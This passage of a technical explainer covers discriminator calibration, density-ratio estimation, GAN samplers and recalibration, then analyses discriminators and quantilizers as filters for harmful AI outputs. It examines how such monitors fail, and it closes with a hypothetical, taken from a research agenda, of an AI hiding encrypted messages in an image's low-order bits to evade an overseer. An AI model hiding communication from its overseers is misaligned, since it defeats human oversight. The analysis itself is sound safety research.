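The opposite problem arises when the discriminator is too weak. Arora and colleagues consider a discriminator with N parameters and a generator that draws only from a fixed list of m real images. If m is somewhat larger than N/ε², no setting of the parameters lets the discriminator beat random guessing by more than ε on the training objective. For a million parameters and ε = 0.1, this threshold is 100 million images, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

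The proof relies on the fact that a network with N parameters can represent only a limited variety of discriminators. If a list of real images is long enough, every one of these discriminators has nearly the same average score on the list as on all real images. Training the discriminator on more real images does not help, because the limit comes from its size.

An ideal discriminator would score images on the list near 0 and all other real images 1. The limited one does almost as well as it can on its objective by scoring everything 0.5. That constant score is calibrated, but an ideal discriminator reaches it only when the generator has matched the data. Arora and colleagues prove that a mixture of a moderate number of generators can produce nearly the same outcome without matching the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a small distance measured by a restricted class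 of discriminators may mean that the distributions are close or that the class is too weak to detect the difference.

The theorem alone does not show that practical generators exploit this weakness, because a list of 100 million images is long. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) cites a follow-up by Arora and Zhang as empirical evidence that trained generators produce a limited variety of outputs.

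### Ratios too large to estimate

Even when the distributions overlap and the network has the right form, one classifier can fail to estimate the ratio. Let real examples follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and generated ones a Gaussian with mean 10 and the same standard deviation. Then

log p(x)/q(x) = 50 − 10x

A typical real example, at x = 0, has a log ratio of 50, so it is about 5 × 10²¹ times as likely under p as under q. A typical generated example, at x = 10, has a log ratio of −50. The average log ratio over real examples is the KL divergence between the two distributions, which here is 50 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

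An engineer now draws a million examples from each distribution and fits a logit of the form a(5 − x), for which the correct slope is a = 10. Examples near x = 5, where the classes meet, are the most informative about the slope, but that point lies five standard deviations from both means. On average, only 0.6 of the two million examples fall on the wrong side of it. The expected total log loss is 1.7 for the correct slope and 2.4 for a slope of 20, which would put the typical log ratio at 100. That difference is too small to distinguish the two slopes. If no example falls on the wrong side, the training loss keeps falling as the slope rises and never reaches a minimum. The slope then depends on when training stops or on a penalty the engineer has added.

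The number of samples needed to certify a KL divergence grows exponentially with the divergence, so more data is not a practical fix when the divergence is large. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) gives this limit, building on *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018). Suppose a method takes n samples from each of two distributions and returns a lower bound on their KL divergence that is valid with high probability for any distributions. Then, with high probability, the bound is no larger than log n. For a million samples, log n is 13.8 nats. Certifying 50 nats would take about 5 × 10²¹ samples.

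The limit applies to methods that assume nothing about the distributions. Someone who knew that both were Gaussians with standard deviation 1 could estimate the two means from 100 examples each and get a typical log ratio of 50, give or take about 1.4. The sample contains the information needed to estimate the ratio, but training with the classification loss uses hardly any of it because nearly all the examples are already easy to classify.

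In *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) call this the density-chasm problem and find that it appears once the KL divergence exceeds about 20 nats. Long texts can easily exceed that threshold. If human and model text differ by an average of 0.1 nats per token (a word or piece of a word), a 500-token answer has a typical log ratio of 50 nats.

To isolate the cause, Rhodes and colleagues compared a very narrow Gaussian with a broad one, using a classifier that had the correct form and only one parameter. They found the parameter's best value by grid search, so neither the model nor the optimiser could be the cause. The estimate was still far off with 10,000 samples, and increasing the number of samples exponentially reduced the error only linearly.

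They replace the hard comparison with a chain of easier ones. They mix real and generated examples in gradually changing proportions, train a classifier between each pair of neighbouring mixtures, and multiply the estimated ratios. For text and other discrete data, they replace parts of one example with parts of another. In the Gaussian example, ten equal steps produce intermediate distributions with means 1, 2, 3 and so on, each with standard deviation 1. Neighbours overlap so much that the best classifier is right only 69% of the time, and its many errors make it possible to estimate the slope accurately. At x = 0, the ten log ratios rise from 0.5 to 9.5 in steps of 1 and add up to 50.

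On the narrow Gaussian, the chain did better with 100 samples than a single classifier did with 100,000. On Gaussians with 320 dimensions, it gave accurate estimates up to 80 nats. These results are consistent with the log n limit because the method gives an estimate with no guarantee, and the classifiers in these tests had a form that suited Gaussian data.

One weakness of the chain is that it can apply a classifier far from its training data. In the example, the last classifier learns to separate distributions with means 9 and 10, but the calculation applies it at x = 0. It gives the right answer there because the true log ratio and the model are both straight lines. Rhodes and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch but did not find it harmful in their experiments, and they suggest that sharing parameters between the classifiers helps. *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios* (2026)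 still lists it as a problem for methods that use intermediate distributions.

Later methods replace the separate steps with a continuous path and add up the change in the log ratio along it. *Dequantified Diffusion-Schrödinger Bridge for Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) describes the first of these methods, DRE-∞, as a continuous extension of the chain. It also builds paths whose intermediate distributions cover more of the space. *Density Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths* (2025) tested another variant on Gaussians whose means differ by 4 in every dimension. This variant was more accurate than an earlier path method after the same number of training steps, and each step took about 5 milliseconds instead of 15.

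Adding up the changes usually requires many evaluations of the network, and recent work tries to reduce the number. *Diffusion Secant Alignment for Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) reports a mean squared error of 0.72 at 40 nats with only two evaluations, while the 2025 bridge method had an error of 500. This comparison favours the newer method, which was designed for few evaluations. *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) approximates the whole sum in one step. All of these methods need samples from both distributions, as *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields* (2026) points out. During adversarial training, an engineer would have to fit the path again whenever the generator changed.

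How much the error matters depends on how the score is used. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) recommends dividing p by the average of p and q, because the result stays bounded even when p/q grows without bound. The result, 2p/(p + q), is twice the ideal discriminator's score. In the Gaussian example, log ratios of 50 and 100 both give a score indistinguishable from 1, so an operator who uses the score to block or pass examples in an equal mixture will not notice the error. If a system uses the logit as a reward, as AIRL does, the reward includes the full error.

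### A generator that keeps changing

During adversarial training, the discriminator always learns from a generator that is about to change. In the earlier example, the model's shares of A, B and C shifted from 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10 to 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01. The table shows the effect of keeping the discriminator that was ideal before the shift.

| Answer | Old score | Actual share of human answers after the shift | Share of all answers after the shift |
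|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

The discriminator's ECE rises from 0 to 0.19 although its parameters stay the same. Multiplying all the odds by one factor would correct the scores after a change in the base rate, but not here, because the correct odds halve for A and increase by factors of 2.6 for B and 10 for C.

Brock and colleagues observed how fast this can happen in a large network. When they froze the generator and kept training the discriminator, the discriminator remained stable and its loss fell slowly towards zero. When they froze the discriminator and kept training the generator, the generator's images collapsed at once and the discriminator's loss rose above 300, from a normal range of 0 to 3. With the hinge loss, a value that high means the scores were far on the wrong side of the decision boundary. The generator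 is trained to cause such errors, so this shift is far from random.

Training the discriminator to its optimum before each generator update can make the generator hard to train. Arjovsky and Bottou prove that, with the original objective and barely overlapping distributions, the generator's training signal vanishes as the discriminator approaches the ideal one. A common alternative objective avoids this but gives very unstable updates. Engineers therefore limit the discriminator, for instance by penalising steep changes in its score. Brock and colleagues found that a penalty of the usual strength made BigGAN's training stable but cut a standard measure of image quality by 45%. Engineers make such choices to improve the generator, not to keep the discriminator's scores close to p/(p + q).

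Memorisation can also make a discriminator's scores drift during training. A discriminator that is already confident and correct about its real examples learns almost nothing from them. Brock and colleagues suggest that the generated examples then push all scores down until the discriminator misclassifies many real images, at which point the scores jump back up. If they are right, copies of the discriminator saved a short time apart can give the same image quite different scores.

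### When minimising a proper loss is enough

None of this proves that a discriminator's scores must be badly calibrated. Calibration requires much less than the ideal ratio, as the constant score of 0.5 shows, and Błasiok and colleagues work out how much less. Their exact test allows any function of the scores. For real networks, they prove a version that allows only simple corrections, which add to the logit a function of the logit with slope at most 1 and size at most 4. Let G be the largest reduction in expected log loss that any such correction achieves. They measure miscalibration by the smooth calibration error S, the largest average of

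(y − f) × η(f)

where y is the label, f is the score, and η is any function with values between −1 and 1 and slope at most 1. They prove that 2S² ≤ G. If no simple correction lowers the log loss by more than 0.02, for example, S is at most 0.1. The converse also holds approximately, so a nearly calibrated classifier leaves little for a correction to gain.

Błasiok and colleagues suggest a possible reason why many deep networks are well calibrated. A few extra layers can make a simple correction to the logit, so a large network trained until no easy improvement remains should already include it. Logistic regression can't do this because its logit is linear. They present this explanation as a heuristic, and the theorem does not guarantee that training will find the correction.

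Adversarial training makes the condition hard to meet. The loss must be proper, which excludes BigGAN's hinge loss. The condition also concerns expected loss on the whole population, which can differ from training loss. Błasiok and colleagues set this difference aside, which they consider reasonable when a model sees each example only once, as in much language-model training. A discriminator may see every generated example once, but it usually sees the same real examples many times. BigGAN's discriminator reached 98% accuracy on training data but only about 50% on validation data, which shows that training loss and population loss can differ greatly.

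The theorem also assumes a fixed distribution, but each generator update changes it. For the three answers, the old scores have an average log loss of 0.748 after the shift. Scoring every answer 0.5 would reduce this to 0.693, and replacing each old score with the new frequency would reduce it to 0.668. The discriminator could therefore satisfy the condition before an update and fail it right after. Further training may close the gap, but only if the discriminator learns faster than the generator changes.

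An engineer who wants a usable score is more likely to get one after adversarial training ends. The engineer can freeze the generator and train a new discriminator with log loss on unseen real examples, then check its calibration by fitting a correction on one set of labelled examples and measuring the loss on another. If the correction lowers the loss noticeably, the scores need recalibration. Otherwise, they are probably close to calibrated for that generator, though they may still be almost all 0 or 1.

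## Testing and repairing a discriminator's calibration

Engineers usually discard the discriminator once adversarial training ends. Two groups instead used it to select among the finished generator's outputs. Their methods need the density ratio itself, so they show how calibration errors hurt results in practice.

### Selecting outputs by density ratio

*Discriminator Rejection Sampling* (Azadi, Olsson and colleagues, 2018) describes a sampler that accepts a generated example x with probability r(x)/M, where r = p/q is the density ratio and M is its largest value. For the answers A, B and C in the earlier example, the ratios are 1.5, 0.78 and 0.1, so the sampler accepts every A, 52% of the Bs and 6.7% of the Cs. Of 1,000 model answers, 400 As, 260 Bs and about 7 Cs remain, which matches the human proportions of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. A threshold on the score could not reproduce these proportions.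 For example, keeping only answers with scores above 0.5 would leave only As, although people answer B 39% of the time.

In practice, Azadi and colleagues estimate M from 10,000 generated examples. A few very large ratios can then make nearly every acceptance probability tiny. In one test on 20,000 generated images, 98.9% had an acceptance probability below 1 in 10,000. They therefore shift the logit of every acceptance probability by a constant, which multiplies the odds of acceptance by a fixed factor. This saves computing time but changes what the sampler produces. In the example, a factor of 10 would raise acceptance to 92% for B and 42% for C. The accepted answers would then be 44% A, 51% B and 5% C, which is closer to how often the model gives each answer than to how often people do.

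Turner, Hung and colleagues (2019), in *Metropolis-Hastings Generative Adversarial Networks*, avoid M by comparing two examples at a time. Their sampler, MH-GAN, holds a current example x, draws a candidate x′ from the generator, and replaces x with probability

min(1, r(x′)/r(x)), where r(x) = D(x)/(1 − D(x))

The chain starts from a real example, usually runs for 640 steps, and outputs its last example. If it has accepted no candidate by then, it restarts from a generated example, so it never outputs the real one.

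A candidate A always replaces a current C, but a candidate C replaces a current A only 6.7% of the time. If the chain holds A, B and C in the human proportions, a move from A to C has probability 0.60 × 0.10 × 0.067 = 0.004, and a move from C to A has probability 0.01 × 0.40 × 1 = 0.004. The other pairs balance in the same way, so the proportions don't change.

A discriminator can rank samples correctly and still give the sampler the wrong ratios. Suppose it scores A, B and C at 0.90, 0.50 and 0.10 instead of 0.60, 0.44 and 0.09. The order and the area under the ROC curve stay the same, but the ratios become 9, 1 and 0.11. The sampler would then produce A 88% of the time, B 12% and C 0.3%.

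### The Z test

To check calibration, Turner and colleagues use a statistic from Dawid. For N held-out examples with labels y (1 for real, 0 for generated), it is

Z = Σ(y − D(x)) / √( Σ D(x)(1 − D(x)) )

Suppose a discriminator's scores on 1,000 randomly drawn examples add up to 500, but 560 of the examples are real. If the scores were calibrated, the label of an example with score D would have variance D(1 − D). If these variances add up to 160, the number of real examples has a standard deviation of 12.6. Dividing the difference of 60 by this standard deviation gives a Z of about 4.7. A calibrated classifier gives a Z between −2 and 2 about 95% of the time, so these scores fail the test. Z grows with the sample size as well as the error, so it can't be used to measure the size of the error. The same proportions in 10,000 examples would give a Z of 15.

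Turner and colleagues trained DCGAN, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They computed Z for its discriminator after each of the first 60 passes through the data. Z ranged from −77.57 to 48.98, while they would expect a calibrated classifier to stay within 3.35 of zero after allowing for 60 tests. The change of sign shows that the discriminator's scores were too high on average at some points in training and too low at others, so no single correction fitted at the start would have worked throughout.

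The test is seriously limited because it compares only totals. On a set with equal numbers of real and generated examples, even an uninformative constant score of 1/2 gives a Z of zero. Turner and colleagues saw something like this on the celebrity-face dataset CelebA, where training became unstable for about 20 passes and produced what they call trivially calibrated classifiers.

Badly calibrated scores can also pass the test. Suppose half of the examples score 0.9 and the other half score 0.1, but the shares of real examples in the two halves are 0.6 and 0.4. The errors cancel and Z is close to zero, but the sampler would use ratios of 9 and 0.11 instead of 1.5 and 0.67. A reliability diagram would reveal the problem.

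### Recalibration on held-out examples

Turner and colleagues repair the scores with data held out from the discriminator's training. They set aside real examples, for instance 10% of the training data, add an equal number of generated ones, and fit a function from the raw score to the label. If the discriminator has memorised its training images and scores them all near 1, a function fitted to those images would leave those scores uncorrected.

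They tried three kinds of function. Logistic recalibration passes a straight-line function of the raw score s through a sigmoid, which leaves two numbers to fit. Beta recalibration has three:

C(s) = σ(a log s − b log(1 − s) + c)

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, this returns the original score. Different values of a and b let it correct high and low scores by different amounts, which a single slope cannot do.

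Isotonic recalibration assumes only that a higher raw score should never get a lower probability. Suppose equally large groups of examples score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the shares of real examples are 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9. The middle two shares are out of order, so the method pools those groups and gives both a probability of 0.45. It can fit almost any rising curve, but it needs more data than the other two methods and can give extreme probabilities at the lowest and highest scores. If every held-out example in the top group is real, the group gets a probability of 1 and an infinite ratio. A chain that reached a generated example in that group could then move only to another example in the group.

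After recalibration, Z for DCGAN on CIFAR-10 stayed between −2.91 and 3.60, and the three methods did about equally well. This is weaker evidence than Turner and colleagues suggest when they call it almost perfect calibration. Z tests little besides whether the average score equals the share of real examples, and all three methods normally make the two equal on the calibration set. Z would therefore be small on new data with the same mixture even if the fitted curve had the wrong shape.

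The effect on the sampler's output is better evidence. The table gives Inception scores, which are higher when a separate image classifier confidently assigns each image to one class and the images cover many classes. WGAN has a Wasserstein critic, so the samplers can't use the critic's scores without recalibrating them.

| Method | DCGAN, CIFAR-10 | DCGAN, CelebA | WGAN, CIFAR-10 | WGAN, CelebA |
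|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 2.879 | 2.332 | 3.073 | 2.788 |
| Rejection sampling, raw scores | 2.977 | 2.511 | – | – |
| Rejection sampling, recalibrated | 3.073 | 2.869 | 3.137 | 2.861 |
| MH-GAN, raw scores | 3.113 | 2.682 | – | – |
| MH-GAN, recalibrated | 3.379 | 3.106 | 3.305 | 2.889 |

For DCGAN on CIFAR-10, the sampler with raw scores gained 0.234 over the generator alone, and recalibration added another 0.266. On CelebA, the corresponding gains were 0.350 and 0.424. Recalibration accounted for slightly more than half of the improvement in both cases, without changing the generator or the discriminator. Isotonic recalibration had a slight advantage.

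A sampler that preferred easily recognised images could also raise the Inception score, so the score does not show whether the ratios are correct. Turner and colleagues ran a more direct test on synthetic data made of 25 equally common clusters, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far the clusters' shares of the output were from equal. With recalibrated scores, MH-GAN's divergence was on average a fifth of rejection sampling's. The sampling methods also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of recalibration.

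Azadi and colleagues also had to recalibrate their discriminator, because their image network used the hinge loss. They added a layer on top of the trained discriminator and trained that layer with log loss on 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images. Rejection sampling then raised the Inception score of their best network on ImageNet from 62.36 to 76.08.

### What recalibration cannot recover

A recalibration function sees only the score. Cranmer, Pavez and Louppe (2015), in *Approximating Likelihood Ratios with Calibrated Discriminative Classifiers*, prove when this is enough. If the raw score s(x) rises strictly with the true density ratio, then

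p(x)/q(x) = p(s(x))/q(s(x))

The right-hand side is the frequency of that score among real examples divided by its frequency among generated ones. An engineer can estimate both frequencies from histograms of the score, which is a single number even if x is an image with thousands of pixels. Dividing them gives r because all examples with the same score have the same ratio r, so real examples with that score are r times as frequent as generated ones.

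If examples with different ratios share a score, as they do under the hinge loss, the same division gives only the ratio for the group. Recalibration can therefore give wrong ratios for individual examples even when the discriminator's decision boundary between real and generated examples is correct. Turner and colleagues say that because they recalibrate, the discriminator's probabilities can be wrong as long as this boundary is correct. Suppose a discriminator scores A at 0.9, B at 0.2 and C at 0.3. The boundary at 0.5 is in the right place, since A is the only answer that people give more often than the model does. But B and C are in the wrong order, so isotonic recalibration pools them. People give B or C 40% of the time and the model 60%, so both answers get a ratio of 0.67, although the true ratios are 0.78 for B and 0.1 for C.

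The sampler would then produce A 60% of the time, B 33% and C 7%. A has the right share, but C appears seven times too often. B is still about five times as common as C, as it is in the generator, whereas people give B 39 times as often as C. A correct decision boundary is therefore not enough. The remark would hold for a discriminator whose boundary is correct at every threshold, which amounts to ranking all examples by their true ratio.

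A histogram would do better in this example, because B and C have different scores and a histogram's calibrated values need not increase with the score. It could assign them 0.44 and 0.09. However, a histogram needs more data, since each bin must have enough examples of both classes. Cranmer and colleagues describe both methods.

The pooled scores are also perfectly calibrated. Of the examples in an equal mixture that score 0.40, 40% are human. No test that uses only scores and labels can detect the error, so Cranmer and colleagues use a check that also uses the examples. The engineer weights each generated example by its estimated ratio and trains a new classifier to distinguish the weighted examples from human ones. If the ratios are right, the two sets have the same distribution and the area under the new classifier's ROC curve is 0.5. With the pooled scores, the weighted answers contain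 too many Cs and too few Bs, and an ideal new classifier would reach an area of 0.545.

The check can miss a difference if the new classifier is weak, but it still helps distinguish a badly trained discriminator from a badly calibrated one. If the check fails with raw scores and passes after recalibration, the discriminator's ranking was sound. If it still fails after recalibration, the discriminator needs more training or better features.

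Ding, Wang and Welch (2019), in *Subsampling Generative Adversarial Networks*, object to both samplers for this reason. They argue that adversarial training doesn't reliably produce a nearly ideal discriminator, so they estimate the density ratio separately. A network trained to classify images turns each image into a list of features, and a small second network estimates the ratio from those features. The second network's training loss includes a penalty that pushes the average ratio over generated images towards 1, which is the average for the true density ratio.

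They also check for memorisation by comparing the estimated ratios of real training images with those of held-out real images, and they choose the penalty strength that makes the two sets of ratios most similar. They report that the method substantially outperforms rejection sampling and MH-GAN on synthetic data and three image collections. This fits the theorem, since a new estimate can correct a ranking that recalibration leaves unchanged.

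### How other sciences use and check the ratios

Particle physicists need simulated data in which outcomes occur with the right frequencies. Simulating how particles stop in a detector is slow, so they train generators to imitate the simulation and then correct the generators' statistics with a classifier. In *DCTRGAN*, Diefenbacher, Eren and colleagues (2020) train this classifier after the generator is finished, then weight each generated example by its estimated density ratio. The weights bring averages and histograms closer to those of the full simulation, though they don't make any single example more realistic.

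With these weights, a physicist needs about N × W generated examples to measure the frequency of a rare kind of event as precisely as N real examples would, where W is the weight of that kind of event. If the generator produces it at a tenth of its proper rate, the weight is 10, and matching 1,000 real examples takes 10,000 generated ones. If the generator never produces an event that occurs in the real data, the weight would be infinite and the method fails. Diefenbacher and colleagues therefore regard weighting as a refinement for a generator that is already good. In their tests on three mixtures of Gaussians, the weights brought the generator's density visibly closer to the true one.

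Correct weights average 1 over the generator's outputs, so averaging them is a check that takes very little computation. The distorted scores of 0.90, 0.50 and 0.10 fail it badly, with an average weight of 4.1. The pooled scores pass it, even though C's weight is almost seven times too large.

In *Bias Correction of Learned Generative Models using Likelihood-Free Importance Weighting*, Grover, Song and colleagues (2019) apply the same idea outside physics, using a calibrated network trained on log loss. To limit the damage from extreme weights, they try dividing each weight by the sum of all weights in the sample, raising the weights to a power below 1, and setting a minimum weight. Dividing by the sum worked best. It also cancels any error that multiplies all ratios by the same factor, such as one caused by a wrong base rate in training.

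In one test, they use a learned model of a simulated robot's movements to predict the total reward that a control program would earn in a task. Each prediction averages over sequences of 100 steps.

| Task | True reward | Prediction without weights | Prediction with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 36.7 | 100.4 | 25.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 241.7 | 204.0 | 217.8 |
| HumanoidStandup | 14,170 | 8,417 | 9,372 |

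The weights helped in every task but left large errors. The weight of a sequence is the product of 100 ratios, so small errors compound. If each ratio were 5% too high, the product would be about 130 times too large. Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights would remove an error common to all sequences, but not one that varied between them.

Grover and colleagues also used weights to correct quality scores for generated images. The corrected scores moved towards those of real images but remained well outside the margin of error, and the researchers conclude that the method reduces bias without eliminating it. In another test, on handwritten characters, their classifier gave low weights to some reasonable-looking images. They suspect that artefacts such as a tiny blurred speck were the cause. A speck can be strong evidence that a machine made the image, so a low weight may be correct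 even if the character is legible.

The most extensive evidence on the reliability of such ratios comes from simulation-based inference, which uses a simulator to find which parameter values, such as the masses of two colliding black holes, could have produced an observation. In neural ratio estimation, a classifier learns to tell matched pairs of parameters and simulated observations from randomly shuffled pairs. The ideal score again gives a density ratio. Multiplying a parameter value's prior probability by this ratio gives its probability after the observation. If ten values are equally likely beforehand and one has a ratio of 5, its probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

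*A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues, 2021) tests such estimates using the regions of parameter values they imply. A 95% region is the smallest set of values with a total estimated probability of 95%. The scientist simulates many observations from known parameters and counts how often the region contains the true value, a frequency called the expected coverage. If 95% regions contain the true value only 80% of the time, the estimates are overconfident and scientists will wrongly rule out plausible values.

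Hermans and colleagues applied the test to several families of methods, including neural ratio estimation, on seven problems ranging from a queueing model to gravitational waves. Training sets ran from 1,024 to 131,072 simulations. Every method was overconfident in at least one setting. Overconfidence was generally worse with few simulations, but using many did not guarantee that it would disappear. It was also worse in methods that repeatedly choose new simulations using their current estimate. They suggest that an overconfident early estimate can keep such a method from simulating plausible values it has wrongly excluded, so the error grows.

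Averaging five separately trained networks consistently raised coverage, though sometimes not enough. A scientist can also recalibrate the results, for example by reporting regions labelled 99% as 95% regions if they contain the truth 95% of the time. This is practical when one network handles all observations, because testing coverage then requires only new simulations. If a method trains a new network for each observation, the test has to repeat the whole procedure. Hermans and colleagues ran it 300 times for each training-set size, which raised the average computing time per method from about 200 processor-days to 2,800.

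Like the Z test, coverage cannot detect an estimator that ignores the observation and always returns the prior probabilities, because such an estimator has perfect coverage. Hermans and colleagues therefore recommend also measuring how much information the estimates add. Coverage is an average over simulated observations, so it guarantees nothing about any single observation, and it applies to real data only if the simulator describes reality correctly.

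Balanced training is a later response to overconfidence. It adds a penalty to the classifier's loss whenever the following condition fails:

average score on matched pairs + average score on shuffled pairs = 1

Every calibrated classifier meets this condition when the two classes are equally common, since its average score over both classes is then 1/2. If D is the classifier's score and D* is the ideal score, the condition also implies that the average of D*/D over matched pairs is at least 1, so the scores are conservative in this sense.

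However, this is the same comparison of totals that the Z test makes, so it cannot rule out overconfidence by itself. Suppose again that the scores are 0.9 and 0.1 in two equally large halves where the true probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. Both scores are far too extreme, but the average scores are still 0.58 on matched pairs and 0.42 on shuffled ones, which add up to 1. The average of D*/D is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 4 = 2, well above the minimum. A scientist who uses balanced training therefore still has to measure coverage.

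*Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) still measures overconfidence by expected coverage. It argues that perfect estimates are unattainable and that avoiding overconfidence is a more realistic goal, because overly cautious estimates do much less harm to scientific reasoning. Whether excess caution is less harmful depends on how the estimate is used. A physicist who fails to exclude a wrong value can collect more data, but MH-GAN's acceptance rule requires the correct ratio, so an overly cautious score distorts its output just as an overconfident one does.

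## From "probably machine-made" to "probably harmful"

A well-calibrated discriminator gives the probability that a person produced an output. To use it as a filter for harm, an operator needs a reason to think that the machine-made outputs are the harmful ones. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, an essay on Arbital, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that a person would almost never take a catastrophic action, so such an action is strong evidence that a machine chose it. A filter that rejects machine-looking actions would therefore also reject catastrophic ones.

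### A game with a human, an imitator and an evaluator

In Christiano's version of adversarial training, a human and an AI system, the imitator, attempt the same task, such as writing an explanatory document. A second AI system, the evaluator, guesses which of them produced each result. The imitator scores when the evaluator mistakes its work for the human's. The human always completes the task, but tries to have the result mistaken for the imitator's, and so avoids methods that the imitator can't copy.

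After training, the imitator usually acts without supervision. Occasionally, the system pauses before carrying out an action. The human, who has not seen that action, produces an alternative, and the evaluator classifies which of the two came from the imitator. If the evaluator is right, it scores 1 and the imitator scores -1. If it is wrong, the scores are reversed. Christiano adds in parentheses that the operator can also reject any action that the evaluator rates as probably the imitator's.

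These payoffs would not give the operator a usable score for this. Like the rewards for Cai and colleagues' first critic, they depend only on whether the guess is correct, so they don't train the evaluator to output how likely each source is. The evaluator also compares two actions, while a filter has to judge one. The operator would need a separate score for single actions, trained with a proper loss.

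Christiano states that the human must be very unlikely to act catastrophically and that the evaluator must be intelligent enough to recognise a catastrophe. The argument also depends on a third premise, which he does not state, that the evaluator's probabilities are accurate for catastrophic actions even though it has had almost no examples of people taking them.

### What an exact density ratio would guarantee

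If all three premises hold, the argument gives a numerical bound. Let p(x) be the probability that the human produces output x, and q(x) the probability that the model does, on the same prompts. A share e of the human's outputs is harmful. The filter accepts x only if the model is at most c times as likely as the human to produce it, so that q(x) ≤ c × p(x). Summing over the harmful outputs that the filter accepts gives

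Σ q(x) ≤ c × Σ p(x) ≤ c × e

The left-hand side is the share of all model outputs that are harmful and get through. For a discriminator trained on equal classes, the rule accepts scores of at least 1/(1 + c). Christiano's suggestion corresponds to c = 1 and a threshold of 0.5, while c = 10 lowers the threshold to 0.09.

Suppose one human output in a million is harmful and c = 10. Then at most 1 in 100,000 model outputs is both harmful and accepted. If the filter accepts half of the model's outputs, at most 2 in 100,000 accepted outputs are harmful.

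The operator can run this filter without defining harm or labeling harmful examples. The inequality holds for every set of outputs at once, so it covers harms the operator never thought of, provided that people rarely cause them. The operator does need to know e, which takes a lot of work to establish. An auditor who wanted 95% confidence that e is below one in a million would have to review about 3 million human outputs and find nothing harmful.

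Even with exact ratios, the discriminator's score doesn't measure how likely an output is to be harmful. If all outputs with a given score have the same density ratio, the harmful share is the same among the model's outputs with that score as among human ones. Suppose 1% of human outputs and 10% of model outputs score 0.09, and 1 in 10,000 of those human outputs is harmful. Then 1 in 10,000 of the model's outputs with that score is harmful too. In an equal mix of human and model outputs, an output with this score is 91% likely to be machine-made and 0.01% likely to be harmful. If all of the human's harmful outputs have this score, e is one in a million and the model's accepted harm is exactly c × e, so the bound can't be tightened in general.

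The bound is also useless unless the generator already imitates well. In the earlier example of two Gaussians with means ten standard deviations apart, a filter with exact ratios and c = 10 would accept only about one generated example in a million. Dividing c × e by that share gives a number above 1, so the accepted examples could all be harmful. To accept half of the generated examples, the operator would need to set c to about 5 × 10²¹. Human and model texts of a few hundred words can differ by this much.

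### The same bound in quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's work on quantilizers uses the same inequality. *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an agent that starts from a distribution of actions, for example how likely a person is to take each one. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top 10%. Suppose a person is equally likely to take any of 1,000 actions. The agent chooses among the best 100, so each of those has a probability of 1/100 instead of 1/1,000. No action becomes more than ten times as likely, so the agent's expected harm is at most ten times the person's, however harmful each action is. For an agent that picks from the top 1%, the factor is 100. Taylor also shows that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that keep to such a limit.

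A quantilizer satisfies the limit by construction, because it only reweights actions from the human distribution. A filter has to estimate the ratio for outputs from another source. In principle, adversarial training could also impose the limit if the discriminator placed bets on "machine", winning 1 when right and losing 10 when wrong. With equal classes, the expected gain from betting on x is proportional to q(x) − 10p(x), so a bet is profitable only where the model is more than ten times as likely as the human to produce x. A generator that leaves no profitable bets satisfies the limit everywhere, but in practice the guarantee covers only bets the discriminator can find.

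There is no established method for building a quantilizer. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter calls training one an open problem, and LessWrong's *Quantilization* page describes the idea as more a theoretical tool than a buildable design.

MIRI reports that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and a filter has the same weakness. If a filter with c = 10 checks each of a plan's six steps separately, the complete plan can be 10⁶ times as likely under the model as under the human. If people carry out harmful plans one time in a million, the upper bound on the model's probability of doing so is 1, which rules nothing out. The tenfold limit still holds if a plan's harm is the sum of its steps' harms, but not if harmless steps combine into a harmful whole. The filter could judge complete plans instead, but the probability ratios would be larger and harder to estimate.

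### Errors on outputs that people almost never produce

If the discriminator underestimates q/p by a factor of k on harmful outputs, the true q/p of the harmful outputs that the filter accepts can be as high as k × c, and the bound becomes k × c × e. With k = 100, the limit in the example rises from 2 in 100,000 accepted outputs to 2 in 1,000. Overestimating q/p makes the filter reject more outputs than it should, but doesn't let harmful ones through.

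Underestimates are hardest to prevent for harmful outputs. Suppose an engineer trains a discriminator on 100,000 human and 100,000 model outputs, and 1 in 10,000 model outputs is harmful, which is 100 times the human rate. The training set would then contain about ten harmful model outputs and, nine times out of ten, no harmful human ones. An ideal discriminator would score harmful outputs about 0.01. A discriminator that scores everything 0.5 has a total log loss of about 139,000, and learning to recognise the ten harmful outputs would reduce that by at most 7. Learning almost any small difference in style between the two sources would reduce it more.

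A network with enough capacity may still learn those ten examples, but they give it little basis for scoring a different kind of harmful output that appears after training. A calibration test on held-out data would not reveal the problem, because scoring the harmful outputs 0.5 instead of 0.01 adds at most 0.00003 to the expected calibration error.

### Harms that the discriminator cannot detect

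More training data would not help if the discriminator cannot recognise the harm. In the 2016 research agenda *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues consider training one system to answer questions as a person would, while a second tries to tell its answers from human ones. They point out that if the second system understands grammar but not content, the first will learn only to write grammatical answers.

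They describe a harder case in which extra intelligence does not help the overseer. One system draws pictures of cats, and another must check that the pictures carry no hidden messages to a third party. In an ordinary picture, the lowest-order bits, which change each pixel's brightness too slightly for anyone to notice, are random. The first system replaces them with a message encrypted with the third party's public key. Without the matching private key, the overseer has no effective way to tell this message from random bits.

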